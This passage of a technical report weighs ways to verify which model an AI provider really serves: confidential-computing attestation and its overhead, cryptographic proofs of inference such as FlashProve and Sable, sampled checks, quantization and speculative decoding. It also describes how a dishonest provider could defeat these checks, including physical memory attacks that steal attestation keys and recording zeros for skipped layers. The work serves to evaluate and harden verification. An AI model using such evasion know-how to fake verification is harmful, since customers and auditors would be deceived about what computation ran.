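| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Range of batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Cai and colleagues | 1 H100 | vLLM, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | 1 H100 | vLLM, one request at a time | 15.4% |

Vendors produced several of the low figures, but two university groups also measured single-digit losses, and Tinfoil, which has the same commercial interest as Confidential.ai, published some of the worst figures. So the low losses are real, although vendors chose favourable conditions for their headline figures, and a provider with good engineers could expect to reach them on a single server.

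Some requests would benefit more than others. The law firm sends a long contract and wants a short list back, so most of the work is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill makes the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once. Asad and Grunseid found that with a 1,024-token prompt on eight GPUs, the loss was about 1% for a 2,048-token answer and 14% for a 256-token answer.

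The loss also depends on how the model is laid out across GPUs. With prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, which is closer to the law firm's case, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% when the attention computation was divided between two GPUs. Another model lost only 1.9% with a layout that avoids this division. A provider could therefore reduce the loss on such requests, though it might have to rearrange a system tuned for other purposes.

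### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

All these figures come from single servers, but large providers often spread the work over several. They may run prefill on one machine and decode on another, and send the model's stored record of the prompt between them. Normally the network card can read this record directly from the GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks that route, so the data must go from the first GPU to its server's processor, then to the second server's processor, and then to the second GPU. At each end, the data cross the slow encrypted channel between GPU and processor. Asad and Grunseid explain why this makes it harder to divide work between machines, but they did not measure the slowdown. For a provider that has built its service around fast connections between servers, it could easily be larger than the 3%.

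Asad and Grunseid also left out start-up time and attestation. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, when a machine starts, and adds no delay to individual requests. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, supports this. Its extra attestation layer caused no measurable slowdown on an H200 beyond that of an ordinary confidential machine. Slow starts could still inconvenience a provider that adds and removes servers as demand changes through the day. Verifiable serving would also need a signature on every response, a small computation that these benchmarks do not include.

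Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to diagnose slow performance. It disables the timers and profiling tools that show which kernels are slow, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is working on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a development mode that keeps the encryption but restores the performance counters. Engineers could reproduce some problems in that mode, but they could not observe them on the machines that serve customers.

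New hardware should remove much of this overhead. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a standard called TDISP that lets a GPU join the processor's TEE and read its protected memory directly over an encrypted link, without going through the bounce buffer. TDISP could also restore the direct route between network cards and GPUs. Blackwell GPUs can support the standard, but the processor, firmware and drivers must support it too. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid reported that this support was not yet shipping for their set-up.

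### Which chips can attest

Large providers serve models on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. Song objects that attestation ties a verification scheme to particular GPUs and "does not extend to TPUs or Trainium". If so, a provider with a mixed fleet could attest only some of its responses, and would have to route verified requests to the machines that support attestation.

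Google's consumer service, Private AI Compute, runs confidential inference on TPUs, so the objection about chip coverage is too broad in their case. When Google introduced the service in late 2025, it published a summary of an outside audit but not the source code, so outsiders could not check for themselves what the attested software did.

When Google serves its own model on its own TPUs, it is both the provider and the chip maker, so a customer who doubts Google's word about the model has little reason to rely on a signature from Google's chip. The signature is more useful when another developer serves its model on TPUs, because it comes from a company that did not make the promise about the model. Amazon's Trainium chips would raise the same problem. Nvidia's documents cover only its own chips, so they do not resolve Song's objection about Trainium either.

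Coverage is also limited within Nvidia's range. Nvidia supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but the server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE features, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. In August 2025, their list of processors did not include Nvidia's Grace, which the company pairs with Blackwell GPUs in its largest systems. On Hopper, several GPUs can work together in confidential mode only in one type of air-cooled, eight-GPU server. Blackwell also has a limit of eight GPUs, while Rubin extends the protected area to a full rack of 72.

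A provider that spreads one copy of a model over more than eight GPUs would therefore have to change its layout or wait for the newer racks. Replacing a fleet takes years, and a provider probably wouldn't do it just for attestation. But this obstacle should shrink as providers buy new hardware for other reasons.

### How much confidential capacity there is

There is little public information about supply. Asad and Grunseid switched the same eight B200s in and out of confidential mode, so a provider that already owns suitable servers may not need to buy new chips. It would still have to adapt its software and operations and accept lower throughput.

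Renting the capacity can be harder. Google Cloud offered confidential H100s only in single-GPU machines, according to Wang and colleagues, and one H100 cannot hold the largest models. The B200 servers that could hold them have reached the rental market more recently. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026), a summary of company news from March, describes the cloud company Corvex as among the first with production-ready confidential computing on such systems. The claim is promotional, but it suggests that few others offered it at the time.

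On October 21, 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier model developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies and other third parties, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia also says its GPUs will help expand Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential inference service. Both developments may make confidential capacity more common by adding demand from large companies.

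Confidential Bare Metal is meant to protect the developer, though. In Nvidia's description, AI labs operate and verify the servers themselves and keep the infrastructure owner outside the trusted area. The law firm would get evidence about the lab only if the lab shared the attestation reports and let outsiders examine the software.

### When the suspected party owns the machine

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for people who run software on somebody else's computer. It protects them from the owner's system software and administrators, but less well from someone who can open the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE in AMD's server processors, explains that some physical attacks can break the TEE's guarantees. These attacks require special equipment and possession of the running machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise say that Nvidia's design addresses "basic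 physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks".

This limit may be reasonable for private inference, where the main dangers are outside intruders and curious employees, and the provider's locks and guards help keep both away from the hardware. In verifiable serving, the customer wants protection from the provider itself. A provider that runs its own data centre already has physical access to the machines and controls the guards.

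In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that the exclusion matters in practice. In their attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, someone with physical access attaches a device to a server's memory and extracts secrets from the TEE. The equipment for such attacks cost less than $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defense, traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt their memory.

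*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the secrets TEE.fail recovered included a key that Intel's attestation depends on. This is worse for verifiable serving than exposing a few prompts, because someone with such a key could sign a valid report saying that a machine runs the promised software and weights when it runs something else. Nvidia's GPUs offer no independent protection against this, because they rely on the TEE of the processor beside them.

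These results also make the distinction between basic and sophisticated attacks look less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list preventing data leaks through devices attached to the memory bus as a goal of Nvidia's design. But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect the processor's memory, and that protection failed.

Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents a software-only attack that recovers a root secret for attestation from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. Customers therefore have to refuse attestation reports from vulnerable chips as well as from vulnerable software releases.

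AMD has responded by adding defences against some of the attacks on memory, and *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the company has begun to exclude fewer physical attacks. A full repair requires new chips, because the part of the processor that encrypts memory has to change, so servers already in use would stay vulnerable. The change is possible, since an earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted this type of attack. But chip makers chose the present method partly to keep memory fast, and they would have to give up some speed or find another way to preserve it.

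How much this weakens attestation depends on what the customer suspects. Without attestation, a provider can move requests to a cheaper model by changing a setting, perhaps without anyone thinking of it as fraud. Attestation would force the provider to tamper with hardware, forge reports and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet. This strongly deters a large company with many employees and a reputation to lose. It is a weaker deterrent for a small host with a few staff, and a single stolen key might let such a host sign reports for many machines. A customer that believes its provider would commit fraud should not rely on attestation from hardware in the provider's own building.

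### Putting the machine under someone else's control

*TEE Anchor* points out that servers in tightly guarded places, such as a cloud company's data centre, are harder to attack physically. One remedy is therefore for the provider to rent servers in a data centre it has no access to, so that it would need the cloud company's help to tamper with them. Many smaller hosts could do this easily, but a company that runs its own data centres would have to move some of its service into another firm's building, which would be more of a business decision than a technical one.

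The cloud company hosting the machine also has to be independent enough of the AI developer to refuse to help it tamper with the hardware. Some cloud companies hold large stakes in the developers they host, which gives them a reason to protect those developers' reputations. The customer also has to know where the machine is. An ordinary attestation report shows that a chip is genuine, but not whether it sits in a guarded data centre or on the provider's workbench. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential machine runs in a particular data centre.

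*TEE Anchor* suggests supplementing the chip's signature with an organisation's endorsement of the machine. A stolen processor key alone would then not convince a customer who requires both. For private inference, the provider's own endorsement might be enough, because it shows that the machine belongs to the provider and not to an intruder. For verifiable serving, the endorsement has to come from someone else, such as the cloud company or an auditor with access to the servers.

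Another approach is tamper evidence, which makes physical interference easier to detect afterwards. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards for its Private Cloud Compute servers during manufacture and keeps the scans permanently. It later scans a sample of the servers in use, which should reveal any added or altered components. This does not fix the weakness in memory encryption, but it makes attackers more likely to be caught.

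Apple also prevents an attacker from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server. This protects privacy but does little against model substitution, because a provider trying to save money has no need to target particular people. The scans would be more useful against substitution if an independent inspector made them. The inspector would need to examine the servers before they went into service, seal them, and return without warning to check a sample. A provider would have to pay for the visits and let outsiders handle machines that hold its most valuable models.

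## Cryptographic proofs: cost and coverage

The security of a proof of inference does not depend on who owns the machine. If the cryptography holds, a provider cannot make a valid proof for an answer that breaks the proof's rules, even if it opens its servers, replaces the firmware and copies the keys. This protection takes far more computation than confidential mode. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, is the most efficient full proof system that Song knows of, and it needs at least 70 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. It also proves an integer version of the model, whose answers differ slightly from those of the version a provider would normally serve, and a faster prover would not remove that difference.

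### How a proof works

The provider first commits to the weights. It encodes them with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded values, and hashes the result into a Merkle tree like the one Modelwrap builds. The root hash is the model commitment.

The system's designers also have to express the model's computation as arithmetic constraints, which are equations between integers that all hold only if every step is correct. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which already has this form. For steps that lack it, such as the exponential function inside attention, the designers fix a public table of inputs and outputs, and the proof has to show that every pair the model used appears in the table.

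For each request, the provider commits to the intermediate values of the computation and proves that the constraints hold. Checking them one by one would take as long as the inference, so the checker tests random combinations instead. Suppose that one layer multiplies a matrix of activations $A$ by a matrix of weights $B$, and the provider claims that the result is $C$. If the claim is true, then for any vectors $x$ and $y$

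$$x^\top C\,y = \sum_k (x^\top A)_k\,(B y)_k.$$

If even one entry of $C$ is wrong and the vectors are random, the two sides almost certainly differ. The checker would still have to compute a sum with thousands of terms, and it has no copy of $B$. A protocol called sumcheck solves both problems. In each round, the provider uses a fresh random number to replace its claim about the sum with a claim about a sum half as long, until the claim concerns a single value. The provider then opens the commitment at that point, and the checker compares the opened value with the claimed one. The proof works backwards in this way from the answer to the prompt.

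The provider must not be able to predict the random numbers. The software therefore derives them from a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far, which also means anyone can check the proof later, on an ordinary processor, without contacting the provider. A cheating provider could keep changing its commitments in search of numbers that let a false proof pass, so each attempt must have a very small chance of success. Solberg (2026) puts this chance at about $2^{-103}$ for *Sable*, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai.

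Proving inference takes a lot of computation because the prover has to encode the model's intermediate values, hash them and prove how they relate. In ordinary inference, the GPU discards most of these values as soon as it has used them. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups.

### How fast proofs have become

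Early systems proved the outputs of small image classifiers. zkLLM later handled language models of up to 13 billion parameters and took just under fifteen minutes to prove one inference, according to Solberg. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof of a 400-billion-parameter model before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That is about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on the same model, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable.

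Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

Much of the speed comes from this structure. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover's work grows with the number of parameters a token uses, not with the size of the whole model. The prover also loads the weights from the server's main memory one layer at a time, so a single 80 GB GPU is enough, although the server needs about 290 GB of main memory. It proves requests in batches after the model has answered them.

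Batching greatly reduces the proving time per request. Proving one full-length request of 1,024 tokens takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, while a batch of 24 takes 221 to 226 seconds, or a little over 9 seconds each. But batching adds delay, because the provider must collect 24 requests and then work on them for almost four minutes. The law firm could accept that delay, since it can read the list of clauses while it waits for the proof, but an automated trading system might not be able to wait.

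Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16.5 million requests. The number is limited because FlashProve's method of hiding the weights works for at most 688,127 batches, according to Solberg, and each batch contains 24 requests. Proving that many requests would keep one GPU busy for nearly five years, so the 39 minutes add little to the cost.

The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once for the commitment and then 18.78 megabytes for each proof, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. A firm could easily do this for a few important answers, but it would be awkward on a phone or in software that makes thousands of requests an hour.

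Customers also have to trust the checking program. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. FlashProve comes with two checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference one in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The prover is not formally verified. An error in it could not make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could reveal information the proof was supposed to hide.

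### What the overhead figure measures

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM running the same model at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across the runs and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Song gives almost the same range and describes the baseline as prefill time, which covers reading the prompt but not writing the answer.

The arithmetic fits this description. If 111 tokens a second is 72 times slower than normal, the normal speed is about 8,000 tokens a second per GPU, or 64,000 for the whole server. A server of this kind can read prompts that fast, but it writes answers much more slowly.

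The rate of 110 tokens a second includes tokens that the model reads. Solberg explains that, by default, one FlashProve proof checks a single output token, showing that it is the model's most likely next token given a window of up to 1,024 tokens. *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares the model's name but covers a different verification method, likewise interprets the 58.8 seconds as the time to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

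FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. The provider already has the whole reply, so it can run the prompt and reply through the model together and check each token choice. But this setting uses a looser test than whether each token was the most likely one, and FlashProve does not check random sampling under either setting. If the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

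### What a whole answer costs

The two settings require very different amounts of computation. With the default setting, the provider has to prove each output token separately, so a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt needs 500 proofs. If each proof takes as much time and space as the proof of a full window in a batch, the 500 proofs take about 77 minutes of GPU time to generate, occupy 9.4 gigabytes, and take the customer more than two hours to check. With the optional setting, one proof covers the whole answer and takes about 9 seconds of GPU time, assuming that it takes no longer than an ordinary one.

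The overhead of proving relative to serving also depends on how long the server takes to generate the answer. If each output token takes ten times as much GPU time as a prompt token, a round number chosen for illustration, serving the request takes as much GPU time as reading 5,500 prompt tokens. Proving the answer then takes about 13 times as much GPU time as serving it if done in one pass, and about 6,700 times as much if done token by token. For a long answer, the 72-fold figure is therefore too high under the looser test, which allows a one-pass proof, and far too low under the strict test, which requires a token-by-token proof.

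The cheaper option looks more affordable when priced in dollars. Solberg prices a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which implies a GPU price of about $2.50 an hour. At that rate, 9 seconds of FlashProve costs less than a cent, and 77 minutes costs about $3. A law firm might pay $3 for a proof of one answer on which a large deal depends, but a provider could not absorb that cost on billions of requests.

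### Proving a sample of requests

A provider could reduce its GPU bill by proving only some requests. If proving takes $r$ times the GPU time of serving and the provider proves a share $p$ of its requests, the bill is multiplied by $1 + pr$. With $r = 72$, proving every request multiplies the bill by 73. Proving one randomly chosen request in 1,000 adds 7.2%, or 9.4% at the higher overhead of 94. These increases are within the range of confidential mode's overhead on ordinary software.

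Someone other than the provider has to choose which requests to check, and only after the provider has sent its answers. Otherwise, the provider could use the real model only for those requests. Customers would also have to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

If these conditions hold, sampling can catch a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 10% of requests, and each proof strictly covers a whole reply. Each proof then has a 10% chance of exposing the substitution, and 22 proofs together have a 90% chance. At one proof per 1,000 requests, that takes about 22,000 requests, which a large provider handles quickly.

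A proof of one token is much weaker evidence, because the provider can wait until a proof is requested and then run the real model on the text that the cheap model wrote. The proof is valid if the real model would have chosen the same token at that point, and two related models agree on most tokens. If they agree on nine out of ten, the chance of exposing the provider falls to 1% per proof, and reaching the same level of confidence takes about 230,000 requests.

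Sampling would give the law firm good reason to think that its provider is honest in general, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a proof for its own contract. The firm could ask for that proof separately if the provider offered proofs on request.

### The proved model is not the served model

FlashProve and zkLLM prove integer arithmetic, because the cryptography works with whole numbers. Providers run their models in floating point, a format that rounds after each operation. The integer version therefore closely approximates the served model but sometimes outputs a different word.

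For FlashProve, the most likely token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. These differences add up over a reply. If they occurred independently at the lower rate, the chance that the two models agree on all of a 100-token answer would be

$$(1 - 0.068)^{100} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than one in 1,000. Real disagreements probably cluster where the model is unsure, which would make long agreements more common than this. Still, an honest provider that served the 16-bit model would often be unable to prove its own answers under the strict test. It would have to serve the integer copy or accept the looser one, which also gives a cheating provider more room.

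Production services also choose tokens partly at random, use hidden prompts, call tools and accept long inputs. Forty pages of contract come to roughly 25,000 tokens, but FlashProve's limit is 1,024 and Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384. The startup Attestable says it has made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical, but it also reports a limit of 16,000 tokens and the use of integer arithmetic for matrix multiplication, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable calls both restrictions temporary. For now, none of these systems could prove the law firm's request at any price.

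Longer inputs should become possible. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of researchers' talks, reports that the gap between proving and inference has been closing over the last two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress. But the difference between integer and floating-point arithmetic will remain until either the served model or the method of proof changes. The table compares FlashProve with three designs that change one or the other.

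| Design | What the provider has to serve | Largest complete test | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | An integer copy of a 4-bit model, or accept a looser test | 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | Long inputs and random sampling |
| Sable | One exact integer function | 32 billion parameters, 16,384 tokens | Some accuracy, and secrecy of the weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Its normal floating-point model, with a prescribed sampling rule | 0.6 billion parameters | Any guarantee against cheating below a threshold |
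| Anchuri and colleagues | Its model, while recording the computation | 7 billion parameters | A proof of the whole computation |

### Serving exactly what the proof covers

Sable changes the served model. Solberg starts from an ordinary open-weight model and defines an integer function to replace it. The definition fixes every rounding step, table and tie-breaking rule, so the same prompt and random seed always give the same answer, bit for bit. The provider serves the same function that it proves, so the served and proved computations cannot differ.

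This lets a proof cover much more than FlashProve's does. It covers every token of the reply and the stopping rule, so a provider can't cut an answer short without being detected. It also covers random sampling. The customer sends a fresh random number with the request, and the software derives the seed from that number, the prompt, the model commitment and the sampling settings. The provider therefore can't pick a seed that gives a convenient answer, although it could refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

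On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, proving took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds for 16,384. The longer sequence took slightly longer per token because attention work grows with the square of the length and makes up about half of the total at that length. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

That ratio looks better than FlashProve's, but the baselines differ. Solberg compares the prover with Sable's own serving engine, while a provider would compare it with its own fastest engine. Per token and per active parameter, FlashProve proves a mixture of experts about as fast as Sable proves ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times faster than Sable proves a mixture of experts. FlashProve also hides the weights, which adds work that Sable avoids.

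The main drawback of Sable's approach is reduced accuracy. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of this increase to storing two attention quantities in 8 bits. The loss on practical tasks was smaller. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

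Many customers might accept such a loss in return for a proof, and providers already serve quantized models. But the provider would have to replace software it has spent years tuning for speed with an engine that reproduces one function exactly. On some inputs, an intermediate value leaves its allowed range and the function has no defined result, so the provider cannot answer.

A closed-weight provider could not use Sable in its present form, because the customer has to see the full text the model read, including any system prompt, and the proofs gradually reveal the weights. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg presents the current version as a tool for auditors of open-weight models and plans a second layer of proofs that would shrink the first and hide its contents.

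### Checking samples of the real computation

FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher, keeps the floating-point model and changes the proof. While the model answers a request, small pieces of added software record the numbers that pass between its operations. The provider then commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment selects random blocks of computation and random output tokens to check.

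The proof recomputes each selected block's output from its recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output. The two may differ only by rounding error, within bounds the provider committed to beforehand. Each check starts from the model's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier layers do not build up, and Song therefore does not need an integer copy.

The number of checks follows from simple probability. If a share $s$ of the computation is wrong, then $k$ random checks all miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$. A provider could retry with new commitments until it gets a lucky selection, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service. At the default threshold, $s$ is one half, and 105 checks give

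$$2^{64} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-41}.$$

Song divides 315 checks among three pools, one for computation on the input, one for computation on the generated text and one for the choice of tokens. The pools have to be separate because of requests like the law firm's. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, writing the answer takes only about 5% of the computation. If there were a single pool, a provider could write the whole answer with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold.

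The proof gives no guarantee below the threshold. The allowance of just under half applies to each pool separately, so a provider could also replace almost half of the output tokens. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of checks to 2,073 and the proving cost by a factor of 6.6. Song's defence of the default is convincing for model substitution, because a provider that mixed two models within each response would have to keep both in memory and would save at most half of the computation. The checks detect the simpler approach of sending whole requests to the small model.

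Other shortcuts are harder to catch. In one test, Song skipped half the layers and recorded zeros as their inputs. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so almost every check passed, although the model had done 38% less work. Song fixed this by counting a block as wrong if any step it depends on, up to three levels back, is wrong.

A longer-range version of the trick remains possible. In a model with 80 layers, a provider could process the prompt properly through the first six and record zeros for it in the remaining layers. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song excludes it as an exotic attack, arguing that nobody would build such a system except to defeat these checks, and has not measured how much it harms the answers. Customers who suspect deliberate fraud should not accept that reasoning,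 because a fraudulent provider has a reason to build such a system, though it may satisfy customers who suspect only cost-cutting.

With long inputs, a provider could also take a milder shortcut by skipping the parts of the text with the lowest attention weights. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly what to skip could save 19 to 37% of the computation and stay within the allowance for rounding, even with extra recording. The customer would pay for the skipped computation, but the answer would barely change.

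Song says that the design leaves native serving unmodified. This is true of the model's arithmetic, but the provider has to adopt a particular sampling rule, which reduced generation speed by 3.8 to 7.2% in a test on a small model. The first version also excludes log-probabilities and user-chosen sampling settings, both of which many APIs offer. The design works only if the provider's software stays within the published error bounds. In Song's measurements, one configuration stayed within the bounds and another exceeded them. When the software exceeds the bounds, cheating still fails verification, but an honest provider may be unable to prove its own answers.

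The prototype is also far from production scale. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, more than 600 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. That proof used 153 randomly selected checks instead of 315, which is enough only if the randomness comes from outside the provider, limiting the provider's retries. Song has run parts of the system on larger models, but nobody has shown how much computation a complete proof would take for a frontier model.

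### Opening parts of a recorded computation

Anchuri and colleagues go further and drop the full cryptographic proof. The provider builds a Merkle tree over the record of its computation and publishes the root. It then reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through the computation, and the checker confirms that they match the committed record and that each follows from the ones before it. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to produce evidence from minutes to milliseconds.

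At that speed, a provider could supply evidence for every response, and cost would mostly stop being an obstacle, but the evidence is weaker. Serving a different model should alter almost every path, so a few checks would expose it. A small change is easier to miss. If only 1% of paths showed an error, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding one. Revealing the values also shows the checker part of the computation, which is harmless for an open-weight model but a serious objection for a provider that keeps its weights secret.

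In *Maverick*, the customer's computer verifies the server's matrix multiplications while the model is writing, so the server does nothing beyond ordinary inference. For Llama 4, the customer has to store 3.3 gigabytes, of which 2.1 are the table that turns tokens into numbers. That table is one of the model's weight matrices, so a closed-weight provider would have to give every customer part of the model.

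## Quantization, speculative decoding and batching

Anyone who wants to prove or repeat a computation needs to know exactly how it ran, but fast serving software constantly varies how it runs. Providers store weights at low precision, let small models draft text for large ones, and process many customers' requests together, because each technique lowers the cost per token. The first two can change the model the customer gets, but a provider can address this by stating what it runs and committing to it. Batching is harder to reconcile with verification because, although it doesn't change the model, it changes the last digits of the model's arithmetic. An auditor who repeats the computation may therefore get slightly different numbers even if the provider is honest.

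### Committing to quantized weights

Developers usually release large models with 16-bit weights. A common quantization method divides the weights into small blocks, then stores a short integer code for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. Quantizing to 4 bits cuts a 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales, so the provider needs less GPU memory and each GPU reads less data for every token.

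None of this interferes with verification, because a model commitment is a hash of whatever bytes the provider chooses. Solberg notes that Anthropic's team generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick using a third party's 4-bit release. The integer models that most proof systems use are also quantized. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) justifies this choice by estimating that proving simulated floating-point arithmetic could take more than 1,200 times as long.

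In Song's design, service tiers that differ only in scheduling can share a commitment, but a tier that uses another number format needs its own. The commitment has to cover more than the weight files, because a provider can also quantize the key-value cache (the model's stored record of the text so far) and the values that pass between layers.

The conflict begins when the server uses lower precision than the provider committed to. Song tried this on a small model by quantizing all its matrix multiplications. Steps making up 68% of the computation then fell outside the permitted rounding error, or 100% when Song also counted steps that depended on a faulty one. Both figures exceed Song's default threshold of one half, so the proof would fail.

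Under verifiable serving, a provider could still switch to a 4-bit version of its model at busy hours. It would publish a commitment for each version and attach the matching one to each response. A law firm could then tell which of its contracts the 4-bit version had processed, which it cannot do today.

### A signature on the original weights

Many developers sign the files they release so that users can check where the weights came from. But the file that runs is often a quantized copy that somebody else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that the signature does not carry over to this copy. The signature covers only the original weights, and the bytes of the copy also depend on the quantization recipe, any calibration data, and the software and hardware that did the conversion.

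The quantizer uses floating-point arithmetic to search for the best scale for each block, so its output can depend on the compiler. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once, while others round after each. This small difference can lead the search to a different scale, which changes the stored file. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same weights with the same recipe and get files with different hashes.

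Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models. None of the 198 that contained weight files recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the quantized file from the stated inputs. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so publishers would have to record it elsewhere.

The quantized files were often reproducible once the missing settings were known. In four repositories that disclosed more than most, none of the main 4-bit files could be reproduced from the published information alone. When Liu and Tsai added the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they matched seven of eight quantized files bit for bit on ordinary server processors. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same file on every platform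 they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

Whoever quantizes a model could sign the resulting file, but the signature would show only who made the file. A dishonest party could also sign an altered one. To confirm that the file came from the original model, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

Liu and Tsai studied files that people download, but API customers can face the same problem. If a host commits to its own quantized copy of an open-weight model, the customer can confirm that this copy answered every request. The customer cannot confirm that the copy was made from the developer's release unless the host also publishes the conversion settings. A host could avoid the problem by serving a quantized version released by the developer.

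Outsiders cannot repeat the quantization of a closed-weight model. The developer could instead test and benchmark the quantized weights it serves, which would take some time but no new technology.

### Why speculative decoding can leave the output unchanged

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in one pass, which is faster than making one pass for each token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that if the target accepts 80% of drafted tokens, throughput at the same cost per token rises by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles for Llama 3.1 405B. A provider that adopted a verification method forbidding speculative decoding would struggle to compete on speed or price.

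The standard method has a rule for deciding which drafts to keep. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target assigns to token $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the draft model assigns to it. The draft model picks a token from $q$, and the server keeps it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

If the server rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated:

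$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\; p(y) - q(y))}.$$

Suppose the model is about to state a notice period from the contract, and the next word can only be "thirty" or "sixty". The target model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

- The draft model proposes "thirty" 90% of the time. The server keeps it with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so "thirty" comes out 60% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases the server rejects it. Only "sixty" has a positive value of $p - q$, so the replacement is always "sixty".
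- The draft model proposes "sixty" 10% of the time. Here $p/q$ is 4, so the server always keeps it.

In total, "thirty" comes out 60% of the time and "sixty" 10% + 30% = 40% of the time, just as if the target model had generated the word alone. The draft model was much too confident, but the only effect was to lower the share of accepted drafts to 70%.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the same holds for any number of tokens. The rule outputs a token $x$ as an accepted draft with probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and as a replacement with probability $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$. These add up to $p(x)$. A provider that uses this rule therefore serves the model it advertised, however bad its draft model is.

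### Checking a drafted answer

A verifier sees only the tokens the server outputs, so it needs to know how the server chose each one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking inference by recomputation, outlines a way to do this. The server labels each token as an accepted draft, a replacement, or the extra token that the target model adds after accepting a whole draft. The verifier, which needs both the draft and target models, runs them over the finished text and calculates how likely each token was, given its label and the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested this procedure, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own labels.

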